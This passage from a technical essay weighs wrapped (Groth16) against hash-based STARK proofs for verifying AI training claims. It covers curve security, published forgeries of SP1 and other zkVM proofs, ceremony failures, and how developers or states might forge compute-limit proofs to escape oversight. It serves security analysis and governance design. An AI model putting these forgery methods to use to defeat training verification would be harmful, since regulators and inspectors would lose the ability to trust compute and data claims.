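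The rule would explain why P-384 is an acceptable stopgap, because the curve would still have exactly 128 bits of security under it. But if Hurst is right, the NSA would have recommended P-384 anyway.

Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, extended the concern to BLS12-381, the curve that Ethereum's validators use to sign blocks. According to Halvorsen, he wrote on 6 December that the curve no longer had a comfortable safety margin and that a state might already be able to break it, though he was relying on unverified rumours. *Buterin duda de la criptografía de validadores de Ethereum* (Maldonado, 2026) reports that Ethereum's developers have sped up work on a post-quantum replacement but have set no date for it.

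An N/3 attack would take almost the same amount of work on both curves, but the Foundation calls BN254 insecure, while Buterin is less definite about BLS12-381. They may be describing the same 85-bit security level in different words. BN254 may also have a further weakness, most plausibly through its smaller field, which already makes the sieve more effective. If the N/3 reports are right, moving the wrapper from BN254 to BLS12-381 would protect it against the sieve but add almost no protection against the new attack.

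## Setup and software failures that a wrapper adds

An attacker may be able to forge a proof without breaking the curve. The failures below all came from mistakes in software or in the setup, and none involved solving a discrete logarithm. Any zkVM can have faults in the program it proves or in its STARK. A wrapper adds a circuit, a ceremony and verification keys, and each of these can also fail.

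### Google's proof of a secret quantum circuit

When Babbush and colleagues estimated what it takes to break Bitcoin's curve, they kept their quantum circuits secret and published a proof instead. Adding curve points accounts for most of the attack, so the proof covers a circuit for one point addition. The team wrote a simulator for such circuits as an ordinary program and ran it in SP1, with the secret circuit as private input. The program does four things:

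- It hashes the circuit and publishes the hash.
- It derives 9,024 test inputs from the circuit's own bytes.
- It simulates the circuit on each input and compares the result with the correct sum.
- It counts the gates and qubits, and stops with an error if they exceed the published limits.

The prover can't pick easy tests, because the tests depend on the circuit. A circuit that is wrong on more than 1 per cent of inputs passes all 9,024 tests with a probability of at most 0.99^9024, or about 2^−130. The tests don't need to rule out rarer errors, because Shor's algorithm tolerates a few wrong values.

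The proof doesn't cover the step from one addition to the whole attack. Readers have to accept the paper's argument that 28 additions are enough, each with table lookups that take about 200,000 Toffoli gates. At 2.1 million gates per addition plus the lookups, the total is about 64 million, within the paper's limit of 70 million.

Google's team chose the Groth16 wrapper for secrecy, since SP1's STARKs aren't zero-knowledge. They noted the "practical irony" that a large enough quantum computer could forge their proof. On 17 April 2026, less than three weeks after the announcement, the security company Trail of Bits published the first forgery, made without a quantum computer. The forged proof had better figures than Google's, and Google's original verification code accepted it. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) compares the results.

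| | Google, fewest gates | Google, fewest qubits | Forged proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total operations | 17 million | 17 million | 8.3 million |
| Logical qubits | 1,425 | 1,175 | 1,164 |
| Toffoli gates | 2.1 million | 2.7 million | 0 |

The circuit behind the forged proof actually used about 6 million Toffoli gates, more than twice as many as either of Google's, and no quantum computer could run it. Trail of Bits exploited two mistakes in the simulator. The simulator didn't validate the private circuit file, presumably because every check adds cycles to the proof, so a malformed file could make it run gates without counting them. It also didn't enforce the rule that quantum operations must be reversible, which made the arithmetic much easier to build.

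A count of zero looks suspicious, but the forger could have entered 2 million instead. The program publishes whatever limit the prover sets, as long as its own count stays within that limit.

Google corrected the program, and SP1 needed no change. The corrected program has a different key, so a verifier who requires the new key rejects the forgery. The March proofs lost most of their value as evidence, because anyone could now produce an equally valid proof for the old program.

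The scientific result still holds, because the circuits that another researcher published openly in June need similar resources. Anyone can examine those circuits, so they are better evidence for the estimate than either version of the proof. Gidney, who co-wrote the paper, concludes in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) that the team should have published openly too.

SP1 had proved that a particular program accepted some private input. That establishes the existence of an efficient quantum circuit only if the program measures circuits correctly, but many readers took the circuit's existence as proven. Succinct's *Google Uses SP1 to Prove Quantum Security Threat* describes the proof as showing "the existence of a major quantum breakthrough". The company's security documentation more carefully states that a proof shows a program was executed correctly, not that the program does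 what its developer intended, and that programs must treat private inputs as untrusted. For the training claim, somebody would still have to check that program P trains a model on D and counts its steps correctly.

That check requires access to the code. Trail of Bits found the mistakes only because Google had published its simulator with thorough instructions. L2BEAT lists about two dozen program fingerprints for SP1 6 and marks the code behind three of them as unknown. An outsider learns very little from a valid proof for one of those three programs.

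A program can also inherit a mistake from a library. In *AI meets Cryptography 2*, Chaliasos and Pham (2026) used an AI auditing tool to find a flaw in a library that programs on OpenVM, another zkVM, use to check pairings. The flaw let a dishonest prover make false pairing equations pass, so a program that relied on the library to verify Groth16 proofs would have accepted forged ones. OpenVM's own proof system did not have this flaw, and its developers fixed the library in version 1.6.0.

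All of these mistakes would do the same damage without a wrapper. If Google had published a STARK for the same program, the forgery would still have worked.

### Faults in the STARK layers

Even a correct program offers no protection if the STARK verifier accepts false runs. OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) describes the same mistake in six proof systems: Jolt, Nexus, Cairo-M, Ceno, Expander and Binius64. In each system, the Fiat–Shamir hash that produces the verifier's random numbers left out a value that the verifier later used. A forger could therefore choose that value after seeing the random numbers.

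As a toy example, suppose the verifier accepts when r·v + w leaves remainder 0 modulo 101, where v is the claimed result, w is fixed, and r is the random number. If the hash that produces r covers v, every new v gives a new r, and the forger can only guess. If the hash leaves v out, r stays the same whatever the forger claims, so the forger can solve for v. With r = 7 and w = 20, claiming v = 26 works, since 7 × 26 + 20 = 202 = 2 × 101. Attacking the real systems took more algebra, but OtterSec could use the flaw to prove false statements, such as that Fermat's Last Theorem has a counterexample.

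Each repair took one or two lines, and four of the six teams made theirs within a week. OtterSec plausibly explains why so many teams made the same mistake. Academic papers usually describe the interactive version of a protocol, where the question of what to hash doesn't come up. Engineers then build a zkVM in layers, and those working on one layer may assume that another hashes the value. Ordinary tests don't reveal the omission because they use an honest prover. SP1 had an error of this kind before version 3.0.0, according to GitLab's *Advisories for Cargo/Sp1-Recursion-Circuit package*.

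SP1 also inherited faults from Plonky3, the software library behind its STARKs. L2BEAT lists two from 2025. One affected a size check in FRI and was fixed on 28 March. The other affected the degree check on the polynomial left after the last folding step, and Succinct fixed it in SP1 5.0.0 on 3 June.

RISC Zero's processor circuit had no rule to keep the two inputs of some instructions separate. According to HackenProof's *Circuit Breaker*, a dishonest prover could treat both inputs of a division as the same number and, in effect, claim that 17 divided by 5 leaves no remainder.

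To add recursion, developers have to write the STARK verifier again as a circuit, and they may leave out a check. This has happened to SP1 at least twice. LambdaClass' *Responsible disclosure of an exploit in Succinct's SP1 zkVM* reports that the later recursion stages checked that the program had halted, but the first stage did not. Together with a second flaw, this omission made false proofs possible. The exploit affected version 3, and Succinct patched it before any funds were at risk, according to Blockworks' *Succinct’s SP1 bug sparks transparency debate in ZK security*.

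The second, more recent case affected SP1 versions 6.0.0 to 6.0.2, where the recursion circuit accepted some shard proofs that SP1's ordinary verifier would reject. Lutra Security's *SP1 V6 Recursion Circuit Row-Count Binding Gap* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 8.9 out of 10. Succinct fixed it in version 6.1.0.

L2BEAT credits SP1 6 with 98 bits of proven security. That figure holds only if the code performs every check the protocol requires, so it doesn't measure how hard it was to forge a proof in version 6.0.2.

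### The wrapper's circuit

The wrapper needs another copy of the STARK verifier, written as equations modulo a 254-bit prime. The earlier bound on the chance of forgery assumed this copy is correct. If an equation is missing, a forger can run the ordinary Groth16 prover on a STARK that the real verifier would reject. The pairing check passes because the proof correctly shows that the remaining equations hold.

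An audit contest held from 15 September to 15 October 2025 suggests that this code deserves particular attention. Participants examined about 42,000 lines of SP1 code and found eight vulnerabilities, according to Code4rena's *Succinct Findings & Analysis Report* (2026). Five were in code that SP1 needs only for its Groth16 and PLONK proofs, including the only one rated high and the unchecked root of the recursion list. Some of the five were less dangerous, such as a PLONK verifier that crashed on malformed proofs.

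The high-rated flaw involved the awkward 31-bit arithmetic that the wrapper has to do in a 254-bit field. The circuit must check that a number v is small enough. To do so, it asks the prover for a 7-bit high part and a 24-bit low part, and then tests the size of each. But the circuit never tested whether

v = 2^24 · high + low.

A dishonest prover could supply any two small parts, even two zeros, for a v that was far too large. Unless a later equation ruled it out, the circuit would continue with an invalid number. The missing equation appeared in another function in the same file, and four participants noticed that it was absent here. The contest covered work in progress, so the finding doesn't show that any released wrapper had this flaw.

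An earlier release had a similar flaw. GitLab's *sp1-recursion-gnark-ffi has insufficient range checks of BabyBear arithmetic* (2024) reports that functions for calculating inverses used numbers from the prover without checking their size. An audit had already covered this code. Succinct added the checks in version 1.2.0 of the package.

Missing equations are easy to overlook because honest proofs still pass. zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected* describes a 2019 bug in a circuit library that could have let a thief drain Tornado Cash. One line of code assigned a value without adding the equation to enforce it.

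Another missing equation remained in Zcash's Orchard pool from 2022 until an auditor found it in May 2026. It could have let someone create counterfeit coins. Because the pool is private, nobody can tell from the blockchain whether anyone did, according to *Six Teams Shipped the Same ZK Verifier Bug*. Neither of these circuits was a STARK wrapper, but a forgery through a flawed wrapper would be just as hard to see. A regulator could detect it by asking for the inner STARK and checking it with the ordinary STARK verifier, provided that verifier was sound.

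### The ceremony

In early 2026, attackers and white-hat hackers emptied two blockchain applications whose developers had skipped the last step of the Groth16 setup. zkSecurity describes these as the first known exploits of live zero-knowledge circuits. Both projects used snarkjs, a common tool for generating Groth16 keys, which sets γ and δ to the same placeholder value in every new key. Contributions in the second phase of the setup are supposed to change δ, but neither project had any, so γ and δ were still equal.

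The developers had in effect published the value of δ, so anyone could use the earlier forgery that requires knowing δ. With δ equal to γ, the forger only has to set C to −L.

Veil, a privacy pool modelled on Tornado Cash, lost its whole balance of 2.9 ether, worth about $5,000, in one transaction. White-hat hackers then used the same method to withdraw more than 99.9 per cent of the tokens held by Foom, a lottery, on two blockchains before a thief could. zkSecurity estimates that the tokens were worth about $1.4 million, while rekt.news' *The Unfinished Proof* (2026) gives $2.26 million. One of the rescuers kept $320,000 as a reward, according to rekt.news.

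Neither application wrapped a STARK, but the developers of a Groth16 wrapper have to complete the same step, as Succinct did for SP1. The mistake is easy to detect, because anyone can compare the two points in a verification key. After the exploits, the security company Dedaub scanned many Ethereum-compatible blockchains and found no other vulnerable verifier with significant funds or recent activity. zkSecurity admits that its own auditors could have missed the problem, because clients often leave deployment out of an audit. It now plans to insist on reviewing deployment.

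Even a completed SP1 setup is secure only if at least one participant in each of its two phases was honest. If everyone in the second phase pooled their secrets, they would know δ and could forge proofs. If everyone in the first phase did so, they would know x, α and β, and could use them to calculate the point (1/δ)G from the published points, which would also let them forge proofs.

According to L2BEAT, the first phase of the setup for SP1 6.1.0 consists of 54 contributions to Perpetual Powers of Tau, a public ceremony. Succinct ran the second phase and supplied six of its 18 contributors, so this phase requires more trust in Succinct.

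A conspiracy among all 18 ceremony participants seems much less likely than another coding error, and every known failure has been an error. But the known failures don't rule out a conspiracy, because forged proofs from a dishonest ceremony would look exactly like genuine ones.

### Verification keys and versions

A change to the wrapper's circuit requires a new second phase of the setup and a new verification key. SP1 6 has already had more than one ceremony. L2BEAT listed 12 participants for an earlier one and 18 for the one for version 6.1.0. Users have to assess the participants in each new ceremony, whereas without the wrapper they would only have to update their software.

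On an ordinary computer, updating the verifier software also updates the key. Docs.rs' *sp1-verifier 6.4.0* explains that the package includes the Groth16 and PLONK keys, which should change automatically after every release. A blockchain contract, however, keeps the key it was deployed with. A contract deployed for SP1 6.0.2 will accept proofs from the flawed recursion circuit until its developers replace the contract, even though Succinct has fixed the flaw in newer versions.

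An updated verifier may reject an honest proof from an older version, so a regulator who wants to recheck archived proofs has to keep the old verifiers and keys, and a record of each version's known flaws. A proof from version 6.0.2 still passes that version's verifier, but it has been much weaker evidence since the flaw became public in April 2026.

Asking for the last STARK in the pipeline wouldn't help in this case, because that STARK depends on the same flawed recursion circuit. The developer would have to supply the original shard proofs, which the ordinary verifier checks correctly, or prove the whole run again.

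## What wrapping means for proofs about AI training

On a blockchain, a wrapper adds risks but saves a lot of gas. Most people who would check a claim about AI training pay no gas, and the prover may have the means and motive to cheat. Leaving out the wrapper doesn't always avoid elliptic curves, because most proof systems for large AI models already use them.

### What a proof of training can certify

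The example claim had four parts: the training program P, the committed data D, the fingerprint H of the finished model and the limit of T steps. One valid proof can cover all four. For a run too long to prove in one piece, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, describe a way to enforce a compute limit during the run. The developer publishes a maximum number of floating-point operations before training starts. Every later proof about a training step then includes a running total,

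F(t) = F(t − 1) + operations in step t,

and a check that F(t) does not exceed the maximum. This adds one addition and one comparison to each proof.

No proof covers a run that the developer never declared. A developer could prove a small run honestly and train a larger model in another data centre, and only outside evidence, such as records of chip purchases or power use, would reveal the larger run. Even a declared run needs outside evidence, because the developer produces all the commitments and could invent a consistent set for a computation that never took place. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore want an independent device on the cables between the machines to record hashes of the traffic.

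The fingerprint of D fixes the data's bytes but does not show where the data came from. Someone could label a collection of pirated books "licensed news articles", and its fingerprint would still be valid. The statement can include a test of the content, for example that a public classifier flags less than a certain share of randomly chosen entries, but no such test can establish whether a publisher supplied an article.

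*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) studies computations that depend on outside facts of this kind. It shows that zero-knowledge proofs for all such computations are impossible in a standard idealised model, but become possible if the outside source signs each answer. The construction assumes only collision-resistant hash functions, so it needs no elliptic curve. A publisher could sign the articles it licenses, and the training proof could then check the signatures, though the verifier would still have to trust the publisher.

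*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that honest training can still produce a biased model, and that proofs of training usually expose the model's architecture because the verifier needs a description of the computation. It suggests that regulators check such proofs privately and publish a certificate instead. That certificate would need a signature, and if the regulator uses an ordinary 256-bit elliptic-curve key, the public again relies on discrete logarithms being hard to compute, whichever proof system was used.

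Someone also has to check that P trains a model and counts its steps correctly, as the forged proof of Google's quantum circuit showed.

### From logistic regression to language models

In *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (2023), Garg, Goel and colleagues defined what a proof of training should guarantee and built a practical system for logistic regression, a simple statistical model, mainly aiming to reduce the prover's work. When other researchers reran it in 2026 on a model with about 1,000 parameters, committing to the model's weights took 62 minutes and producing the proof took 10 minutes. The proof was 350 megabytes and took 30 seconds to check. A proof that large clearly doesn't end in a pairing-based wrapper. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, one of the researchers called the work "only a first step".

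Proofs for neural networks soon followed. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) proved each update to a network with 10 million parameters in under a second. It saved time by combining the proofs for different layers and training steps without following the order of training.

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas et al., 2024) introduced Kaizen, which uses recursion to merge the proofs of successive steps. The final proof covers the whole training run and stays the same size however many steps the run has. For an image-recognition network with 10 million parameters, proving each step took 22 minutes in the preprint and about 15 in the published version. At 15 minutes per step, a run of 100,000 steps would take nearly three years to prove.

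ZKAudit, another system from 2024, proves a training step of a smaller image network in five and a half minutes. An auditor can also use it to get answers to questions about the private data and weights. According to the *Framework* paper, audits cost from $108 for a copyright check to $8,456 for a check of how the model would have turned out with different data.

The newest systems handle language models with billions of parameters, but they prove less about them. *VeriLoRA* (2025) covers low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the existing weights and trains a small number of extra ones. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that VeriLoRA takes two to four minutes to prove one step for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. A fine-tuning job of 1,000 steps on the largest model would take almost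 three days to prove on one graphics card.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proves this kind of fine-tuning in 17 to 31 seconds per step on two to four graphics cards, and can combine the steps into one certificate. The proof fails if the trainer uses data outside the permitted set, skips an update, or changes the declared settings.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids proving the training steps. The developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then picks test texts, and the developer proves how well the committed model predicts them. The developer can't tune the model to the texts because the weights are already committed. The computation needed for the proof doesn't depend on the length of the training run, but the proof contains no information about the training data or the amount of compute used, so it can't show whether the developer stayed within a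 legal limit on training compute. The paper estimates its timings by adding up measurements of the main operations rather than timing a complete proof.

| System | Largest model in these figures | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time | Needs a secure elliptic curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | 10 million parameters | 15 minutes per step | 1.6 MB | 0.13 s | depends on the commitment used |
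| ZKAudit | 3.5 million | 5.5 minutes per step | 9 kB | 0.006 s | almost certainly |
| *VeriLoRA* | 13 billion | 2–4 minutes per step | – | – | yes |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | – | 17–31 s per step | – | under 0.2 s | probably |
| zkLLMPoT | 1.5 billion | 41–59 s for one test | 17–20 MiB | under 0.5 s | yes |

### Curves without a wrapper

The last column matters because most of these systems would still fail if someone could compute discrete logarithms, even though none of them adds a Groth16 wrapper to a STARK.

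Provers for large models usually rely on the sumcheck protocol. Each entry of a matrix product is a sum of many terms, and sumcheck takes n short rounds to reduce a claim about a sum of 2^n terms to a claim about a polynomial's value at a single point. The prover needs a polynomial commitment to prove that value to the verifier. Xia and colleagues place most large-model provers, including *VeriLoRA*, in a family that uses either Hyrax or a variant of KZG as the commitment. Hyrax requires hard discrete logarithms but neither a pairing nor a trusted setup. KZG, which SP1's PLONK wrapper also uses, requires all three.

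The evidence for the other systems is less direct. ZKAudit's 9-kilobyte proofs are much shorter than a typical STARK, which suggests that it uses an elliptic curve. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* offers homomorphic commitments, which allow arithmetic on hidden values and usually rely on a curve. Kaizen needs commitments that a prover can merge across steps, but this requirement alone doesn't show that it uses a curve.

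zkLLMPoT shows how a broken curve would affect a system without a wrapper. It uses Pedersen commitments in a Hyrax-style layout on the curve BLS12-381. In the simplest version, the commitment to a number m is the point mG + rH, where r is random and nobody knows the number h for which H = hG. Someone who knew h could change m later. Take h = 7 and work modulo 101. The values m = 5 and r = 10 give 5 + 70 = 75, but so do m = 12 and r = 9. A developer could therefore commit to one model, wait for the auditor's texts and then answer with different weights.

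Liang and colleagues calculate about 127 bits of security for their system, assuming that breaking the commitment takes about 2^128 steps. If the reported N/3 attack works on BLS12-381, that falls to about 85 bits. A regulator who asks only whether a proof has a wrapper would miss this possible loss of security.

Engineers could replace the curve in many of these systems. According to Xia and colleagues, the commitment is largely a separate choice from the interactive part of the proof, so the same sumcheck prover can work with Merkle trees. The drawback is proving time. They cite a measurement of 463 seconds to commit to and prove one polynomial with about 270 million coefficients on a fast server processor, and a large model has billions of weights. Graphics cards would reduce the time. For small models, hash-based proofs of training already exist: a STARK for a differentially private linear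 regression on 50,000 samples took less than six minutes to produce and 0.17 seconds to check.

### The distance to frontier models

None of these systems comes close to proving the full training of a frontier model. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has about 30 times as many parameters as the largest model that *VeriLoRA* handles, and pre-training changes all of them, not just a small set of added parameters. Memory is also a problem. Proving one fine-tuning step for a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 2.9 terabytes of graphics memory in total, which fits on an 80-gigabyte card only because the prover processes one layer at a time.

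Ordinary AI chips also round their results in a way that these proofs don't reproduce. Because of this rounding, the order of addition can change the result. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each sum rounds back down, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. The proof systems in the table convert the model to exact integer arithmetic, so they prove a slightly different computation. This is a serious problem for the training claim, because even tiny differences in the final weights give a different fingerprint H. The proof would then apply to a model that is similar to the released one but not identical.

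Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose to solve both problems with a zkVM and random checks. At every training step, the developer publishes Merkle roots for six tables of intermediate values per layer. The auditor later picks a step, and the developer repeats it on the same kind of hardware. A program in the zkVM then checks randomly chosen entries against the published roots, using the chips' rounding rules. Recursion reduces the result to a STARK of about 200 kilobytes.

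By their estimate, checking one full step of Llama 3.1 405B would take about 7 hours on 1,024 graphics cards and cost about $14,000. Proving every step of a 100,000-step run this way would cost $1.4 billion, 14 times the $100 million they assume for the training itself. They instead propose 10,610 mostly small checks for about $326,000, or a third of one per cent of the training budget. The developer would spend another 2 to 10 per cent on hashing and making the hardware's results repeatable.

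The overhead is low because the auditor checks only a random sample of entries. With 4,605 entries, the auditor has about a 10^−20 chance of missing a change that affects 1 per cent of a table, but a 63 per cent chance of missing one that affects one entry in 10,000. The design therefore protects well against a developer who runs a much larger computation than declared, but much less well against a few carefully placed changes.

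A miss probability of 10^−20, or about 2^−66, is the chance that fraud escapes an audit, while the 85 bits of an outer proof measure the computation needed to break its curve, so the smaller exponent doesn't make the audit weaker. The developer must publish the roots before the auditor picks the entries, so each failed attempt exposes the fraud. Someone attacking the curve can work in private until the attack succeeds, then submit a single forged proof that passes verification.

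The design is still a plan, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months. They list 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass of a full language model in the floating-point arithmetic that chips use, which nobody had done as of June 2026. The backward pass is the part of training that calculates how to change the weights. The proposal also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models. Mixture-of-experts models use only part of their weights for each word, and they include some of the largest current systems.

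Proofs of inference, which show only that a model produced a certain output, are improving quickly. Xia and colleagues list one prover that handles at most 174 tokens (short pieces of text) a minute for a model with 124 million parameters, and a system by the company Attestable that handles 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion. Training is harder to prove, but estimates of its cost could become outdated just as quickly.

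### What governance papers specify

Governance researchers saw the potential of these proofs before anyone could build them at a useful scale. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Shavit proposed rules for monitoring large training runs, but judged that zero-knowledge techniques "cannot efficiently execute computationally intensive programs" such as long ones. Baker and co-authors estimated in 2025 that proving a run would take about 500,000 times as much work as the training, and worried that doing so would reveal the model's architecture. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite both assessments, neither of which depends on a particular proof system, and accept them for existing methods.

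*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses the term "zero-knowledge" more loosely. One of its proposals would have an AI system, such as an "Evaluations Bot", examine sensitive material and release only a harmless final result. This could protect secrets, but it isn't a succinct proof. Inspectors would have to trust the AI system and the computer it runs on, and the report warns that such models may not be trustworthy enough and would have to resist manipulation better.

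Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues name RISC Zero as their reference implementation, although their design would work with other zkVMs. The auditor checks the 200-kilobyte STARK directly on a laptop. The public ledger holds only hashes, so nobody needs to verify a proof on a blockchain.

A rule that requires a RISC Zero proof should specify whether it accepts STARKs, Groth16 proofs, or both, because the same software can produce either.

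### Who checks the proof

A regulator, auditor or treaty inspector with a laptop gains almost nothing from the wrapper. A 200-kilobyte STARK takes about 0.16 seconds to download on a slow connection of 10 megabits a second. The laptop in the earlier timings checked one in 12 milliseconds, compared with 5 milliseconds for a Groth16 proof.

The wrapper does offer such a verifier one benefit if the developer uses SP1, whose STARKs aren't zero-knowledge and might reveal something about the data or the weights. A national regulator with a duty of confidentiality might accept that risk. For a rival state's inspector, the risk could rule out an unwrapped SP1 proof, but a zero-knowledge STARK would solve this without an elliptic curve.

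Wrapping helps much more when a smart contract verifies the proof, because every byte costs money on-chain. A contract could plausibly use this to release payment for a fine-tuning job once it has a valid proof. But if a contract only needs to record when a claim was made, it can store a hash, and people can verify the proof on their laptops.

The need for wrapping is less obvious when a small chip checks the proof. Suppose a security chip in a data centre allows further training only after it has checked a proof. The chip may have too little working memory to hold a 200-kilobyte STARK, whereas a Groth16 proof easily fits. But it could instead read the STARK in pieces, since the verifier checks opened positions one after another. Yano's verifier on Solana similarly receives its data in chunks. Reading the proof this way would take more time and engineering.

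A verification key built permanently into a chip can't be updated as it could be on a laptop, so if someone breaks BN254, the owner has to replace the chips. Anyone designing such hardware now has good reason to accept the slower STARK check or to make the verifier replaceable.

### A thousand proofs a year

Small proofs seem most useful in a public registry, where proofs accumulate and many people may want to check them all. The table assumes that developers around the world file 1,000 proofs a year, and it uses the sizes, laptop timings and gas costs from earlier sections.

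| | 1,000 STARKs | 1,000 Groth16 proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Data per year | 200 MB | 0.36 MB |
| Checking all of them on one laptop | 12 s | 5 s |
| Extra proving time for the wrapper, on a laptop | none | 19 hours |
| Data after ten years | 2 GB | 3.6 MB |
| Traffic if 10,000 people download a year's proofs | 2 TB | 3.6 GB |
| Ethereum gas | at least 8 billion | 270 million |

The wrapper makes the registry more than 500 times smaller, but even without it, a year's proofs take up only 200 megabytes, about as much as a few minutes of high-quality video. If 10,000 people each downloaded a year's proofs to check them, the operator would have to serve 2 terabytes a year, which is an ordinary load for a website.

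On Ethereum, at a gas price of one billionth of an ether and $1,700 per ether (roughly its price in early 2026), the STARKs would cost at least $14,000 a year and the Groth16 proofs about $460. Both figures rise and fall with the gas price. Across 1,000 proofs, the saving is less than $14 each. A developer who has spent millions on a training run would hardly notice it, but the customer of a small fine-tuning service might.

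Recursion can combine proofs of unrelated claims, so the registry could merge all 1,000 into one STARK and publish it with a 32-byte hash for each claim, for a total of 232,000 bytes. At 40 gas per byte, posting them would cost about 9.3 million gas, provided that the contract could check the STARK and process the hashes for no more than about 5.5 million. That is roughly a thirtieth of the cost of 1,000 separate Groth16 proofs. Wrapping the merged STARK would lower the cost to about 1.3 million gas, most of it for the claim hashes.

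Batching monthly instead of yearly would shorten developers' wait, and the unwrapped STARKs would still cost about 98 million gas in total, well below the 270 million for separate wrapped proofs. So even on Ethereum, a registry can save more by batching than by wrapping if its users can wait a few weeks for confirmation.

The number of proofs could be much higher than 1,000. Under the plan by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, a single large run leads to 10,610 checks. If the developer filed a separate STARK for each check, the proofs for one run would take up 2.1 gigabytes. Inspectors could still store that easily, and the developer could also merge the proofs.

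The specialised systems would produce larger archives. A thousand proofs from zkLLMPoT would occupy roughly 20 gigabytes and could take up to eight minutes to check. A thousand from Garg and colleagues' system would occupy 350 gigabytes and take more than eight hours to check. Compressing proofs of this size would help people with laptops too, but one more STARK could provide most of that benefit.

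### A prover with the means to forge

In most blockchain applications, the likely forger is an outsider looking for money. With a training claim, the prover has the strongest motive to forge a proof. A company might want to hide a run above a legal compute limit, and a state might want to hide one that breaks a treaty.

These provers also have unusually large resources. At 85 bits of security, the attack on BN254 would need about 3 × 10^27 word multiplications, roughly 80 times as many operations as training Llama 3.1 405B. If a chip could do both kinds of arithmetic equally fast, the attack would cost about $8 billion, based on the $100 million that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume for such a training run. AI chips are much slower at exact multiplication of large numbers, so the attack would cost far more on today's hardware, although purpose-built chips would reduce the cost.

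Few developers would spend billions to hide one training run. But anyone who obtains the setup secret δ can use it to forge all later proofs for the same circuit, so a state that expects to file false claims for a decade could spread the cost over all of them.

The published estimate may also be too high. AI companies and the government agencies they informed were the first to learn of the weaknesses disclosed in December 2026, and an inspector would want to check the claims of these kinds of organisations. In a dispute over a training run, the prover might know about an easier attack months or years before the verifier does. The same could happen with a hash function, but an unwrapped STARK at least has no curve to attack.

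A forged training claim is also hard to notice afterwards. Someone who forges a withdrawal from a privacy pool leaves less money for other depositors, and the shortage eventually becomes visible. A developer who understates the compute used to train a model causes no such shortage, and the model still works and the proof looks genuine.

The trusted setup adds a diplomatic problem. A government with no reason to trust Succinct or any of the seven outside organisations in SP1's current Groth16 ceremony has no cryptographic assurance that the setup secrets were destroyed.

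Two rival states could solve this by each contributing to a new ceremony. Each would then need to trust only its own contributor. This is a good solution for two parties at one point in time, but it becomes harder to maintain as circumstances change:

- A state that joins the agreement later can add its own contribution, but this creates a new key, and the older proofs still depend on the old one.
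- Every change to the wrapper's circuit needs another second phase, so a software repair becomes an occasion for negotiation.
- Each state must be sure that the other has not copied the secret from its contributor's computer.

Even without forging anything, a state that wants an excuse to leave the agreement can claim that its rival knows δ, and the rival cannot prove otherwise. An honest developer has the same problem when a competitor questions an old proof.

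With a STARK, the parties still have to agree on a program, a hash function and the number of opened positions. Rivals may disagree about Poseidon, which cryptographers have studied for far less time than SHA-256. But these choices are public, so each side's experts can examine them. They have no comparable way to check that the secret from a SNARK's trusted setup was deleted.

Finally, training claims can stay relevant for as long as anyone uses the model. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues emphasise that pre-training is the basis for every later version. A fine-tuning proof starts from a model with fingerprint H, and only the earlier pre-training proof links H to specific data and a compute limit. If someone breaks the curve and that earlier proof can no longer be trusted, the limits it proved are no longer established for any model derived from H, even if all the later proofs are sound. The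 developer can reduce this risk by keeping the original STARKs.

### When a wrapped proof may be enough

Some claims stop mattering soon after verification. Suppose a customer pays $5,000 for a fine-tuning job and wants to know that the service used all the data. After delivery, payment and perhaps a few weeks for complaints, hardly anyone will rely on the proof again. A multi-billion-dollar attack makes no sense for a job this small, and a quantum computer built later doesn't matter. The customer's main risk is that someone else breaks the curve and sells or publishes the setup secret while the service still accepts wrapped proofs.

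A wrapped proof is also more useful when the verifier has independent ways to catch a lie. *ReplayAudit* (2026) checks outsourced fine-tuning by using sealed records and replaying selected parts of the job, without relying on a succinct proof. An inspector who combines such a replay with a wrapped proof would accept a false claim only if both checks failed. The replay requires someone with access to the data, the weights and suitable hardware.

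How much other evidence helps depends on which lie the developer tells. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider four ways to exceed a declared compute limit. Suppose the developer can forge the outer proof, but the inspectors have an uncompromised device on the network cables.

| Lie | Main check in the design | Does it survive a forged proof? |
|---|---|---|
| More training steps | compare the device's count with the declared number | yes |
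| More layers | traffic between machines grows with the number of layers | yes |
| Wider layers | open committed weights inside the proof | no, unless the traffic also gives it away |
| Undeclared data | open randomly chosen training inputs inside the proof | no |

Counting the training steps requires no cryptographic proof, but the calculated chance of detecting undeclared data holds only if the proof is sound. If half of the steps used data outside the committed set, seven random checks would normally detect this with a probability of 1 − 2^−7, or just over 99 per cent. A developer who can forge the proof would pass all seven, because the inspectors never see the opened values. The inspectors could ask to see those values and compare them with the Merkle roots themselves. That check relies only on a hash function, but the developer would have to reveal some of the training data.

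## Ending the pipeline with a hash-based proof

A developer who leaves out the Groth16 step can publish the last STARK instead. At about 200 kilobytes, it is already small enough for a regulator or a public registry, and the developer can shrink it by spending more time on proving. The extra time is manageable because the last STARK proves only a single run of the STARK verifier, however long the training run was.

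### What determines a STARK's size

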